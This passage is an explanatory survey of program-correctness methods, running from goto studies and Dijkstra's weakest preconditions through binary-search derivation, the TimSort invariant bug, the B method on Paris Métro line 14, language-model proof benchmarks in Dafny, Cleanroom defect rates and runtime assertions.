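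To look for harm from goto, Nagappan and colleagues examined bug fixes in six projects during the 180 days after a release. In four projects, no fix removed or changed a goto. In the other two, a few fixes did, but none of those gotos had caused the bug. They also report that fixes in the image editor GIMP were disproportionately likely to touch a goto, but this can't be right, because their own count of such fixes for GIMP is zero.

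This is a narrow test, since it ignores bugs that programmers found before release and mistakes in the code after a label. There are also known counterexamples, such as a security hole that Apple repaired in 2014. An accidentally repeated line, "goto fail", had caused the program to skip a check on secure connections. The line jumped forward to error-handling code, a pattern that Nagappan and colleagues call disciplined, yet they mention this case as the kind of complex use that Dijkstra feared.

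The researchers did not try to find out whether Dijkstra's letter made programmers more careful. They had no comparable data from before 1968, and they note that experience alone could have led programmers to the same habits.

### Structured concurrency

The same problem arises when a program does several things at once. In many languages, a procedure can start a background task and return while the task is still running. A programmer reading the call can't tell whether all the work is finished, whether an error could still occur, or whether the task is using memory that the program is about to free. In 2018 the programmer Nathaniel Smith compared this to goto in an essay subtitled "Go statement considered harmful", which refers to the command that starts a background task in the language Go.

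Structured concurrency requires that any task started inside a block must finish before the block does:

```
begin together
    fetch the prices
    fetch the stock levels
end together
combine the results
```

Execution may split in two inside the block, but the block still has one entry and one exit. If neither task changes anything the other uses, each can have its own proof, and both postconditions hold when the block ends. Dijkstra's coordinates need only a small extension, a separate set for each task still running.

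C++ is now adopting this idea. Its standards committee completed technical work on C++26 in March 2026, according to *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026). The new version includes std::execution, a common framework for running tasks in parallel or in the background. Sutter writes that the framework makes it easier to write programs that strictly nest the lifetimes of tasks and so are free of data races by construction. A data race occurs when two tasks access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing coordinates them. Nesting alone doesn't prevent data races, because two tasks in the same block can still write to the same variable.

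Sutter's company already uses std::execution in production, but he warns that it is harder to adopt than most C++ features because it lacks good documentation and some supporting libraries. He advises newcomers to learn it with help from someone who already knows it well.

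## Loop invariants and deriving programs from specifications

Finding an invariant for a finished program can be hard, so in the 1970s Dijkstra started from the postcondition, chose an invariant, and only then worked out what code would preserve it. Hoare was doing something similar. Apt and Olderog describe a 1972 paper in which he developed a program for finding prime numbers together with its proof.

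### Weakest preconditions

The P in a Hoare triple can be stricter than necessary, and it doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. Dijkstra (1975) addressed both problems in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* with the weakest precondition. The weakest precondition of a program S for a postcondition R, written wp(S, R), is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true.

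For an assignment x := E, the weakest precondition for a postcondition R is R with E substituted for x, as in Hoare's assignment rule. Apt and Olderog think this rule probably prompted Dijkstra to work backwards through every kind of statement.

Take the earlier example of setting m to the larger of a and b. The postcondition R is

(m = a or m = b) and m ≥ a and m ≥ b

The obvious way to make m equal to one of them is m := a. To find out when this works, we replace m with a:

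wp(m := a, R) = (a = a or a = b) and a ≥ a and a ≥ b

The first two parts are always true, which leaves a ≥ b. Earlier we wrote this test first and then checked it, but here the calculation produces it. In the same way, m := b works exactly when b ≥ a. At least one of the two conditions always holds, so the program is complete. When a = b both hold, and Dijkstra let the machine choose either assignment. He admitted to considerable mental resistance to such programs, because on the hardware he was used to, a program that behaved differently between runs usually meant the machine was broken.

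To find the greatest common divisor of X and Y, Dijkstra used a loop with two variables, x and y, which start as X and Y. His invariant was that x and y are positive and have the same greatest common divisor as X and Y. Subtracting y from x doesn't change that divisor, and when the invariant holds, the weakest precondition for x := x − y to preserve it is x > y. So the loop may subtract y from x when x > y, and x from y when y > x. The sum x + y falls with each subtraction, so the loop eventually stops with x = y, and their shared value is the answer. Starting from 12 and 18, the pair becomes 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

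Dijkstra wrote that choosing the invariant and the decreasing quantity still took "invention", while designing a choice between alternatives had become fairly routine. He also denied that all programs should be developed this way, and said the method "just gives us another handle".

David Gries turned these ideas into a textbook, *The Science of Programming* (1981). Carroll Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* (1990) extended them by allowing specifications inside programs. In his refinement calculus, m : [P, Q] stands for code not yet written. That code may change only m, and it must make Q true whenever P is true at the start. You may replace the specification with m := E if P implies wp(m := E, Q). By the calculation above, for example, m : [a ≥ b, R] can become m := a. Once you have replaced every specification with code, you have both a program and its proof.

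### Deriving binary search

Binary search finds a key in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The derivation below adapts one by Netty van Gasteren and Wim Feijen, which *a survey of binary search* presents as material for a summer-school course in Taiwan.

The specification is the same as for the earlier search program with gotos (the result is a position of the key, or 0 if the key is absent), except that the n items are now in ascending order.

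It helps to imagine an item at position 0 that is smaller than every key, and one at position n + 1 that is larger than every key. The program will never read either of them. We can then look for a position l such that

list[l] ≤ key < list[l + 1]

Because the list is sorted, everything after l is larger than the key. If list[l] is smaller than the key, everything before it is smaller too, and the key is absent. So once we have l, we only need to check whether list[l] is the key.

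To get an invariant, we replace l + 1 with a new variable r, which may start far away from l:

0 ≤ l < r ≤ n + 1, and list[l] ≤ key < list[r]

Setting l to 0 and r to n + 1 makes this true, even for an empty list. We have reached the goal when r = l + 1, so the loop should continue while r ≠ l + 1. The decreasing quantity is the gap r − l.

Now for the body. While the loop is running, the gap is at least 2, so we can pick a position m strictly between l and r. Moving either end to m will shrink the gap. For the invariant to hold after l := m, we need list[m] ≤ key beforehand, since the other parts already hold. For r := m, we need key < list[m]. One of these is always true, which gives the following program:

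```
l := 0;  r := n + 1;
while l + 1 ≠ r do
    m := (l + r) / 2;
    if list[m] ≤ key then l := m else r := m;
result := 0;
if l > 0 then
    if list[l] = key then result := l
```

The division rounds down. Here is a search for 8 in the list 2, 3, 5, 8, 13.

| l | r | m | list[m] | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 | l := 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | l := 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 13 | r := 5 |
| 4 | 5 | | | the loop stops, and result is 4 |

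The proof works for any m between l and r. Choosing l + 1 every time would give a correct but slow search that goes through the items one by one. The middle is the fastest choice and needs about 30 passes for a billion items.

The loop also never relied on the list being sorted, and we used the sorted order only to interpret the final value of l. Van Gasteren and Feijen therefore considered it a major educational blunder to introduce binary search by comparing it to looking up a word in a dictionary.

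### How often programmers get it wrong

Jon Bentley set binary search as an exercise in courses at Bell Labs and IBM. *The elusive Binary Search* (2010) quotes his report that ninety percent of more than a hundred programmers found bugs in their own programs, and that he wasn't always convinced the rest were correct. This is a teacher's summary and not a controlled experiment, but Reddit readers who tried the exercise failed at a similar rate.

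A quiz in *Communications of the ACM* shows how easily it happens. Its first attempt, rewritten in the notation used here, looks much like the program we derived:

```
i := 1;  j := n;
while i ≠ j do
    m := (i + j) / 2;
    if list[m] ≤ key then i := m else j := m
```

Suppose the list is 3, 5 and the key is 4. Then i is 1, j is 2 and m is 1. Since 3 ≤ 4, the program sets i to 1, its current value, and loops forever. Anyone who tried to show that j − i falls on every pass would notice the problem.

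In his 1983 column *Programming pearls*, Bentley wrote that automated verification was still mostly talk, but that the research had given programmers "a fundamental understanding of computer programming", which he considered far more valuable. Hoare made much the same argument in 1996. Bentley added that most of the work of writing correct programs lay in defining the problem and choosing algorithms and data structures, not in coding.

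It is harder to say whether learning to derive programs makes people write better ones. *A survey of binary search* was written by a teacher who had studied program construction and whose own binary search seemed correct but inelegant. The students made some typical mistakes, but teachers usually know more than their students, so the comparison tells us little about the method. Bentley's classes don't help either, because he reported no comparison between programmers who had learned the method and similar programmers who hadn't.

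### The overflow bug

Bentley proved a binary search correct in *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. About twenty years later, Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the search contained a bug. Bloch had made the same mistake in his version for Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

The mistake was in (low + high) / 2. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and the sum of two positions can pass that limit even though their average never does. Suppose an array has 1.5 billion elements, numbered from 0, and the key is in the upper half. After one pass, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but it wraps around to −2,044,967,297, and half of that is about −1 billion. Java then stops with an error because no such position exists, while in C the results are unpredictable.

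Bloch put the threshold for overflow at 2^30 elements, roughly a billion. Strictly, it takes one more element, because the largest possible sum of two indices in an array of 2^30 elements is 2^31 − 2, which still fits in a signed 32-bit integer.

The failed assumption was that the computer's addition is the same as ordinary addition. In our derivation, m lies strictly between l and r because (l + r) / 2 is their average, which is true for mathematical integers. For 32-bit integers, the weakest precondition of the assignment to m must also include l + r ≤ 2^31 − 1. The invariant doesn't imply this for a long list, so a proof that took the limit into account, as Hoare's 1969 axioms allowed, would have failed at that line.

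Writing low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem because no intermediate value is larger than high. Bloch's first suggestion for C relied on overflow behavior that the language standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct isn't enough and that you have to test it too. But Bentley had tested his program without finding the bug, because exposing it would have required an array so large that, as Bloch himself says, it was inconceivable in the 1980s.

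### A broken invariant in TimSort

A proof attempt can also expose an error that testing has missed. In 2015 de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to verify TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python. They used KeY, a proof tool that works on actual Java code, but couldn't complete the proof because TimSort had a bug.

TimSort divides a list into sorted stretches, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs on a stack, and each run is supposed to be longer than the next two put together. As long as this invariant holds, even a very long list needs only a short stack.

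After adding a run, TimSort merged others to restore the invariant, but it checked the invariant only for the last few runs. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and TimSort adds a run of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, it merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It stops there because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false for the first three runs.

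The team built a list of 67,108,864 elements for which the stack needed 41 places. Java had reserved 40, so the program crashed. Ordinary testing was very unlikely to produce such a list. Java's maintainers had responded to an earlier bug report by enlarging one of the stack sizes, without repairing the invariant.

The team repaired TimSort by making it check one more run. Proving the repaired version correct took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of them done by hand, and the proof left out two long procedures that the tool couldn't handle. But once the team had written the invariant down precisely, they discovered in only an afternoon that TimSort didn't preserve it, so in this case most of the practical benefit came long before the proof was finished.

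### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

A few research teams have proved whole compilers and distributed systems correct, but the best-known commercial case of building software by refinement is a driverless metro line in Paris. Its engineers used Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method. In this method, engineers write an abstract specification and refine it in steps, much as in Morgan's calculus, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. Each step creates proof obligations, statements that a tool or a person must prove to show that the step is correct.

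The Paris transport operator, RATP, adopted B after an earlier project in which engineers wrote a formal model of existing train-control code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the modelling uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

RATP wanted the safety-critical software for line 14 built with B from the start. The line opened in October 1998 with seven stations. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* gives the interval between automatic trains as 85 seconds. Bonvoisin counts 150,000 lines of generated Ada code. A mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives 86,000, perhaps because it covers fewer parts of the system.

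According to the same post, there were 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved almost 92 percent of them automatically, and engineers proved the other 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, at a rate of roughly 15 per working day. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, adds that they left none unproved, but that this work required skilled engineers, some from specialist companies.

This is far cheaper than Maurer's offer of $10,000 to prove a two-page program, but the 7.1 person-months don't include writing the models, which came to about 110,000 lines, more than the 86,000 lines of Ada that the tool generated from them. That fits De Millo and colleagues' complaint about long specifications, although B's models contain the program's design as well as its specification.

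CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official who said in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, says the software is still reliable after more than 25 years. Both the official and CLEARSY had reasons to praise the project, and the official spoke six months before the line opened. The case shows that a company can build software this way at a commercial scale, but we can't tell how many errors the proofs prevented, because RATP also tested the system and nobody built a similar line without B for comparison.

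### Language models that write proofs

Language models can now write many of the invariants that people once had to invent. Most of the recent experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code satisfies them.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that test the repair of existing programs from those that require a whole verified program. DafnyBench, an example of the first kind, removes the invariants and assertions from 782 verified programs, and the model must put back enough of them for the proof to succeed. In the second kind, the model must write both the code and the proof from a specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*,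 collected 12,504 such specifications in Dafny, Lean (a language also used for mathematical proofs) and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs).

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny for a benchmark called LCB-Pro-Dafny. Their system, AxDafny, lets a language model propose a program, runs the verifier, and passes any errors back to the model, for up to 20 attempts. It rejects answers that change the specification or tell Dafny to assume something without proof.

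| Benchmark | What the model must write | Best score for a single model or system |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Invariants and assertions | 92.7% (AxDafny) |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Code and proof | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Vericoding, Verus | Code and proof | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Vericoding, Lean | Code and proof | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Code and proof | 56.4% (AxDafny) |

Bursuc and colleagues report higher headline figures, 82 percent for Dafny, 44 for Verus and 27 for Lean, because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The vericoding scores date from September 2025, so they provide little evidence of how newer models perform.

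The best score on DafnyBench was 68 percent in June 2024. A little over a year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported 89.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Breen and colleagues claim a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but they omit the Bursuc result, which they beat by only 3.5 points. On the contest problems, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded only 11.6 percent of the time, so repeated attempts with feedback made a large difference. Even so, AxDafny solved only 28 percent of the hard problems.

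A verified program may still be useless in practice. AxDafny produced 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium problems, but only 38 passed the contest's original tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is partly because Dafny's translation into Python runs slowly, and partly because the specifications didn't require speed. A search that checks a list one item at a time satisfies the same specification as binary search.

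The specification can also be wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poorly translated. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

Proof may soon be practical for routine use on short functions with good specifications. That would remove much of the tedium Hoare complained about, and some of the invention Dijkstra thought necessary. But most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models start from a specification someone else has prepared. For larger programs, writing and maintaining that specification could still take more effort than the proof is worth. Proofs also remain rare in practice. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 400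 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files.

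## Cleanroom development and its measured defect rates

In Cleanroom development, a team argues that each small piece of a program is correct before anyone runs it. Harlan Mills, who had promoted structured programming at IBM, devised the method there in the early 1980s. *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* (Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues, 1990) traces the name to the dust-free rooms where manufacturers make computer chips, because both try to keep defects out instead of removing them later. A Cleanroom team usually establishes correctness through discussion, without writing a proof, whereas the engineers of the Paris metro line had to prove thousands of obligations with a tool.

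### Boxes and increments

A project starts with a specification in a notation called box structures. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) describes three kinds of box, which give the same outward behavior in increasing detail.

The black box gives the response to each input, given all the inputs before it. Linger's example is a pocket calculator. After Clear, 7, 1, 3, pressing 6 gives 7136. After Clear, 7, 1, 3, +, pressing 6 gives 6.

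The state box replaces this history with stored data. The calculator stores only things like the number on display and any pending addition, rather than every key pressed. The clear box then adds a structured program that computes the response and updates the stored data. This program may use smaller black boxes, which the team refines in the same way.

The team builds the product in small increments that a user could operate. The first might only let users sign on and off, the next might let them move between screens, and later ones add the product's main functions. The basic design gets the most testing because every later round of tests exercises it again.

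### Reviewing an if-statement

Above each control structure, the programmer writes its intended function, which is what the structure is supposed to do. This example comes from Linger:

```
[set y to the absolute value of x]
if x < 0 then y := -x else y := x
```

The reviewers ask two questions:

- Whenever x < 0, does y := −x set y to the absolute value of x?
- Whenever x ≥ 0, does y := x set y to the absolute value of x?

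The answer to both questions is yes. If the programmer had typed x > 0 by mistake, the first question would be about positive numbers, and the answer would be no, since 5 would give −5. Hoare's rule for choices has the same two cases.

A sequence needs one question and a while loop needs three. We can try the loop questions on the earlier division program, assuming that r ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1:

```
[add the quotient of r by y to q, and leave the remainder in r]
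while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

- Does the loop always stop? Yes, because r falls by at least 1 on each pass.
- Whenever y ≤ r, does one pass followed by the intended function have the same effect as the intended function alone? Yes. The pass adds 1 to q, lowers the quotient still to be added by 1, and leaves the remainder unchanged.
- Whenever y > r, is it right to do nothing? Yes, because the quotient is 0 and r is already the remainder.

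The programmer had to describe what the loop does from any starting value of q, not just from 0. This takes some of the invention Dijkstra thought necessary, even though nobody had to find an invariant here.

The number of questions depends on how many control structures the program has, not how many paths run through it. One of Linger's examples, a procedure that moves the odd numbers in a queue ahead of the even ones, needs 15. The whole team must agree on every answer, so an error gets through only if everyone misses it. Linger writes that most questions take a few seconds, and that teams can write the proofs out for software that lives depend on.

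Reviewers can still all miss the same error. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, y := −x fails for the smallest integer, −2,147,483,648, because the positive result is one more than the largest integer that can be stored. A whole team could easily approve the if-statement containing that assignment, just as Bentley approved his binary search.

### Testing by expected use

The developers hand over their code without running it. A separate team of testers estimates how people will use the program and draws random test cases in proportion to the expected use.

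Suppose 32 percent of the commands that users give a database will be updates, 14 percent deletions, 46 percent queries and 8 percent print commands. The testers assign the numbers 0–31 to update, 32–45 to delete, 46–91 to query and 92–99 to print. If they draw 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94, the test is update, update, query, query, update, print. They record how long the program runs between failures and use a statistical model to estimate the mean time to failure from these times. If the quality is too low, the code goes back to the developers.

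This method suits the two kinds of bugs Hoare described. Linger cites an analysis in which fewer than 3 percent of errors caused nearly two-thirds of reported failures, and random use tends to trigger those errors first. The method is poor at finding errors in rarely needed functions, so testers can draw separate tests for functions such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. The estimate also depends on a forecast of how people will use the program, which can be wrong.

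### The student experiment

*Cleanroom software development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) compared 15 teams of students who took a course at the University of Maryland. Each team had six weeks to write the same electronic mail system, and the finished systems ranged from 824 to 2,264 lines. Ten teams took the course in the autumn of 1982 and used Cleanroom, so they could check their syntax but not run their programs. Five control teams took it a year later and could run and debug theirs.

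| Average per team | Cleanroom | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
| Tests passed, ignoring repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Tests passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Versions delivered for testing | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in Cleanroom's favor if the method had no effect. Only the p-value in the last row is below the usual threshold of 0.05. All ten Cleanroom teams made every planned delivery, compared with two of the five control teams.

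One control team was a single experienced programmer, who did rather badly. Excluding that programmer raises the first two p-values to 0.197 and 0.128. Selby also ran the tests himself, and he almost certainly knew which group each program came from, since the groups were a year apart. The researchers themselves described the requirements score as subjective.

Of 28 Cleanroom students, 24 missed being able to run their programs at least somewhat, but missing it was unrelated to the quality of their work. When asked whether they would use Cleanroom again as programmers, 4 of 27 said always, 18 said sometimes, and 5 said only if they had to. They answered just after a graded course, so some may have wanted to please their teachers.

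The experiment's results are weak, but its design is useful. Both groups delivered in increments, and an independent tester ran random usage tests on both groups' software, so neither practice can explain the differences in their results. The groups differed mainly in whether developers could run their own code.

### Satellite software at NASA

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which the agency ran with the University of Maryland and a contractor, had recorded errors in its satellite software since the 1970s. It could therefore compare Cleanroom projects with its earlier ones.

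The first project's software helped determine which way a research satellite was pointing. It had about 34,000 lines, mostly in FORTRAN. Green and colleagues counted roughly 1,670 faults. Design reviews found 32 percent of them (an estimate from a sample), code reading found 53 percent, the compiler 4.5 percent, and testing only 10.5 percent. Testing found 3.3 errors per thousand lines, compared with a typical 6. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the laboratory didn't normally count errors that developers found while testing their own code. The team produced 4.9 lines per staff hour, where 2.9 was typical.

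Other accounts of the same project give different figures. Linger reports 4.5 errors per thousand lines. He may have counted faults, since one error can involve several faults, and the 175 faults found in testing come to 4.4 per thousand in the 40,000 lines he gives for the project. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, reports a 25 percent fall in the failure rate and a productivity gain of about 30 percent, while the early figures imply a 45 percent fall and a gain of nearly 70 percent. The early figures predate acceptance testing, which may explain part of the gap.

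The later projects had mixed results. In *Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory*, McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues (1994) describe the second, a small in-house project, as very successful. The third, a much larger project developed by a contractor, did less well, and McGarry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was its size or the team's lack of training and motivation. According to Linger, the second and third projects together had 4.2 errors per thousand lines in testing, compared with a baseline that Basili gives as 7. Basili calls the results of the fourth, another large contractor project, "very positive".

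The baseline is a problem for all these comparisons. McGarry and colleagues report that the error rate of the division's completed software fell by 75 percent between 1987 and 1993, while the division was trying many changes besides Cleanroom. A Cleanroom project from the early 1990s could therefore compare well with a 1980s average even if Cleanroom had contributed nothing.

### Linger's industrial projects

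Linger compiled results from projects with more than half a million lines in total. His rates cover every error found in testing, starting from the first time anyone ran the code. Here are some of them:

| Project | Lines of code | Errors per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Production-control database, Martin Marietta | 1,820 | 0 |
| Local-network software, IBM | 4,800 | 0.8 |
| Helicopter flight control, IBM | 33,000 | 2.3 |
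| System software product, IBM | 107,000 | 2.6 |
| COBOL restructuring tool, IBM | 52,000 (new code) | 3.4 |
| Second and third NASA projects | 170,000 | 4.2 |
| Graphics layout editor, IBM | 6,700 | 5.1 |

The average for all the projects, weighted by lines of code, was 3.3. The three NASA projects, which had about 40 percent of the code, averaged about 4.3, and the others about 2.6. NASA's software may have been harder to write, but NASA was also using a method that another organization had invented.

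Linger writes that traditional software has 30 to 50 errors per thousand lines when developers first test it, which would make Cleanroom about ten times better. He gives no source for that range. Developers on traditional projects usually test their own code privately and don't report what they find, so there was little data to compare with. These first-test figures also can't be compared with Hoare's estimate of one to ten errors per thousand lines, because Hoare meant errors that reach the customer. Linger reports 0.1 errors per thousand lines for the COBOL tool after deployment, far below Hoare's range, but that is one product.

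About 3.2 of the layout editor's 5.1 errors per thousand lines came from other vendors' code or from misunderstandings of the C language and the operating system's screen functions. The reviews had trouble with these errors. Reviewers can reason correctly about a call to someone else's code only if they know what that code does.

Linger worked at IBM's Cleanroom Software Technology Center, which trained teams in the method, and his list includes no failed projects. Several entries cover only the first increment of a product, and others used only part of Cleanroom. Sommerville notes in *Cleanroom experience* (2008) that most reports of success in industry came from the method's developers, and that nobody knows how well it would work for less skilled or less committed teams.

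### Which part of Cleanroom helped

Cleanroom teams got special training, precise specifications, more review, small increments and usage testing all at once, so it's impossible to tell from a low error rate which of these mattered. In *Learning Through Application*, a retrospective on the NASA laboratory, Basili concluded that large experiments could never cover all the variables.

The evidence for checking each control structure against its intended function is particularly thin, because some of the best-known projects seem to have skipped it. Green and colleagues report that the COBOL team used walkthroughs instead of verification. They also report that its developers came straight from college, so the team's results can't be due to long experience. NASA's readers on the first project went through the code line by line because their training left too little time to learn Mills's technique.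 Linger mentions a database team that found correctness reviews far more effective than ordinary inspections, but he gives no numbers.

In a smaller, more direct test of the technique, the NASA laboratory gave 32 professional programmers three short programs containing known faults. Each programmer tested one program based on its specification, tested another based on its code's structure, and read the third using a method Mills had developed. In this kind of reading, you work out what a few statements compute, combine the results until you know what the whole program does, and compare that with the specification. Reading found the most faults, both in total and per hour.

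The laboratory then introduced code reading into its ordinary projects, but this hardly reduced defects. Basili suspected that people read carelessly because they expected testing to catch their mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, developers who could not test afterwards read more effectively, although he gives no figures. This suggests that the ban on running code helped mainly by making people read carefully, which would also fit the student results.

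The amount of code reading may also have mattered. On the first NASA project, reading took up 52 percent of the coding effort, compared with the usual 15 percent or so. Two people read all the code, and they both found the same fault only 28.5 percent of the time, so the second reader caught many faults that the first missed. An ordinary team that spent as much time reading might have done just as well, but nobody appears to have tested this.

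### What became of the method

Sommerville recalls considerable interest in Cleanroom in the late 1990s, but in 2008 he knew of no recent reports of its use. NASA had already relaxed the rules for its later projects, letting developers compile their code before others read it. Programmers today usually run their code many times while writing it, so Cleanroom's strictest rule, which barred developers from running their own code, did not become normal practice.

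Code review and small increments became part of everyday programming, but neither can be credited to Cleanroom. IBM's Michael Fagan published his code inspection method in 1976, before Cleanroom existed. Random testing based on expected use is also older than Cleanroom; Selby and colleagues cite a 1978 book on it.

The NASA laboratory kept the emphasis on reading and extended it to documents other than code. Basili's group developed techniques for finding defects in requirements, in which each reader takes a role, such as user or tester. These techniques look for mistakes in the specification itself rather than checking a program against it.

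## Assertions checked while the program runs

Turing, Floyd and Hoare used assertions to reason about programs without running them. When Hoare retired from university life in 1999 and joined Microsoft Research, he was surprised to learn that programmers there used assertions to find errors, not to prove programs correct (Hoare 2009, *Retrospective*). Microsoft's programs checked their assertions during overnight tests, and a failed assertion showed programmers roughly where something had gone wrong.

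In Hoare's first job, at the computer maker Elliott Brothers in the 1960s, his test programs sometimes went out of control and overwrote the data he needed to find the mistake. Microsoft later used assertions to avoid this problem. When an assertion failed, it saved a copy of the program's state before a crash could destroy it, and a programmer examined the copy the next morning. Hoare reported that the code for Office contained more than a quarter of a million assertions.

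Assertions became much easier to write once they no longer had to support a proof. A loop invariant in a proof has to be strong enough to imply the postcondition, but a runtime check can be useful on its own, even if it only tests that a list isn't empty. However, each run checks only the values that occur in it.

### An assertion for TimSort

TimSort, the sorting algorithm whose broken invariant de Gouw and colleagues discovered, shows what a runtime check can do. A programmer could have put the invariant, that each run on the stack is longer than the next two put together, right after the code that adds a run and merges others:

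```
for every run i that has two more runs after it
    assert length[i] > length[i+1] + length[i+2]
```

If the condition is true, the program continues. If it is false, the program normally prints the condition with its file and line number, then stops.

In the earlier example, TimSort ended up with runs of 120, 80, 45 and 30. Since 120 is not greater than 80 + 45, the program would stop immediately after the faulty merging step. A list of 275 elements is enough to cause this.

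Without the assertion, TimSort sorts those 275 elements correctly and the test passes. It crashes only on a far longer list, when the stack runs out of room, so the stack's size looks like the problem. The assertion would have pointed to the merging rule.

Experiments with deliberately planted errors also suggest that assertions help with diagnosis. Kochhar and Lo's *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects* (2017) describes one by Briand and colleagues in which assertions detected 75 to 80 percent of the errors. More detailed assertions detected another 10 percent, but that may not have justified the extra work. Briand's team also counted the methods (procedures) between the faulty line and the place where the error came to light. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, reports that assertions reduced this number significantly. It adds that a similar experiment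 by Baudry and colleagues found that adding assertions helped only up to a point, and that their quality mattered more.

### Cost, side effects and wrong conditions

Some checks take far longer than the code they protect. Binary search needs about 30 passes for a billion items, but checking its precondition, that the list is sorted, takes nearly a billion comparisons. Microsoft's programmers therefore removed the slower assertions before delivery. Java ignores all `assert` statements unless the person starting the program turns them on.

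Without the checks, an error that occurs only when a customer runs the program may go unnoticed until it does damage. Hoare's Algol compiler at Elliott Brothers checked every array access against the array's bounds. This slowed programs down considerably, but customers told him they didn't even want an option to turn the checks off. Many teams at Microsoft also left assertions in shipped code, with a recovery routine for when one failed, because continuing in an unexpected state risked a crash.

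An assertion should never do any of the program's real work. Casalnuovo and colleagues reproduce a bug fix from the database MySQL that follows this rule:

```
res := restart the transaction
assert res = 0
```

Putting the restart inside the assertion would make the code shorter, but a version built without assertions would then never restart the transaction, even though every test with assertions turned on had passed.

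The condition can also be wrong. Suppose someone writes the division program with the loop test y < r instead of y ≤ r. Dividing 10 by 5 then gives a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 5. The assertion r < y at the end would expose the mistake, but a programmer who misunderstood remainders might write r ≤ y, and the wrong answer would pass. A condition that is too strict, such as r > 0, would stop a correct program whenever y divides x exactly.

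### QuickCheck and fuzzing

A computer can easily generate thousands of random test inputs, but somebody has to decide whether each result is right. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes presented in 2000 for the programming language Haskell, asks the programmer to write a general property instead of individual answers. For the binary search program, the property could be:

```
if    the list is in ascending order
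then  result = 0 and the key is absent,
      or list[result] = key
```

The first line is the precondition and the rest is the postcondition. By default, QuickCheck tries the property on 100 random inputs, and if it finds one that makes the property false, it prints that input. The programmer doesn't have to work out in advance where the key should be.

The precondition can make random testing inefficient. Ten different numbers in random order have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being in ascending order, so nearly all random lists of that length would be useless for testing the search. QuickCheck therefore lets programmers write their own generators, such as one that produces only sorted lists.

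Fuzzing also runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, often made by randomly altering valid files. A basic fuzzer has no property to check and detects only crashes and hangs. Assertions inside the program let the fuzzer detect wrong internal states too, because a failed assertion crashes the program.

TimSort always sorted small lists correctly, so checking their output would not have revealed the bug. With the assertion, random testing could have exposed it on lists of a few hundred elements, provided the generator produced long sorted stretches. Neither assertions nor random testing would have been likely to expose the overflow in Bentley's binary search, which occurs only in enormous arrays.

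### Do files with more assertions have fewer bugs?

There was little evidence in 2006 about whether assertions improved commercial software. In *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (2006), Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball studied two Microsoft components whose developers had used assertions systematically. They found a statistically significant relationship between more assertions per thousand lines in a file and lower defect density.

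Ganssle reports in *The Use Of Assertions*, a column for embedded systems engineers, that the study covered two releases of each product, ranging from 100,000 to more than a third of a million lines, and counted bugs found after release. Judging by eye from a scatter plot, Ganssle thought that bug rates were much higher below about 10 to 25 assertions per thousand lines, and that the benefit tapered off at around 50 to 100.

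He also reports that assertions detected only 6 to 14 percent of the bugs, which he found hard to reconcile with such large differences between files. The discrepancy may arise partly because assertions had exposed other errors before release, and a count of later bugs would leave those out. Ganssle suspected that disciplined use of assertions was a sign of better development practices overall.

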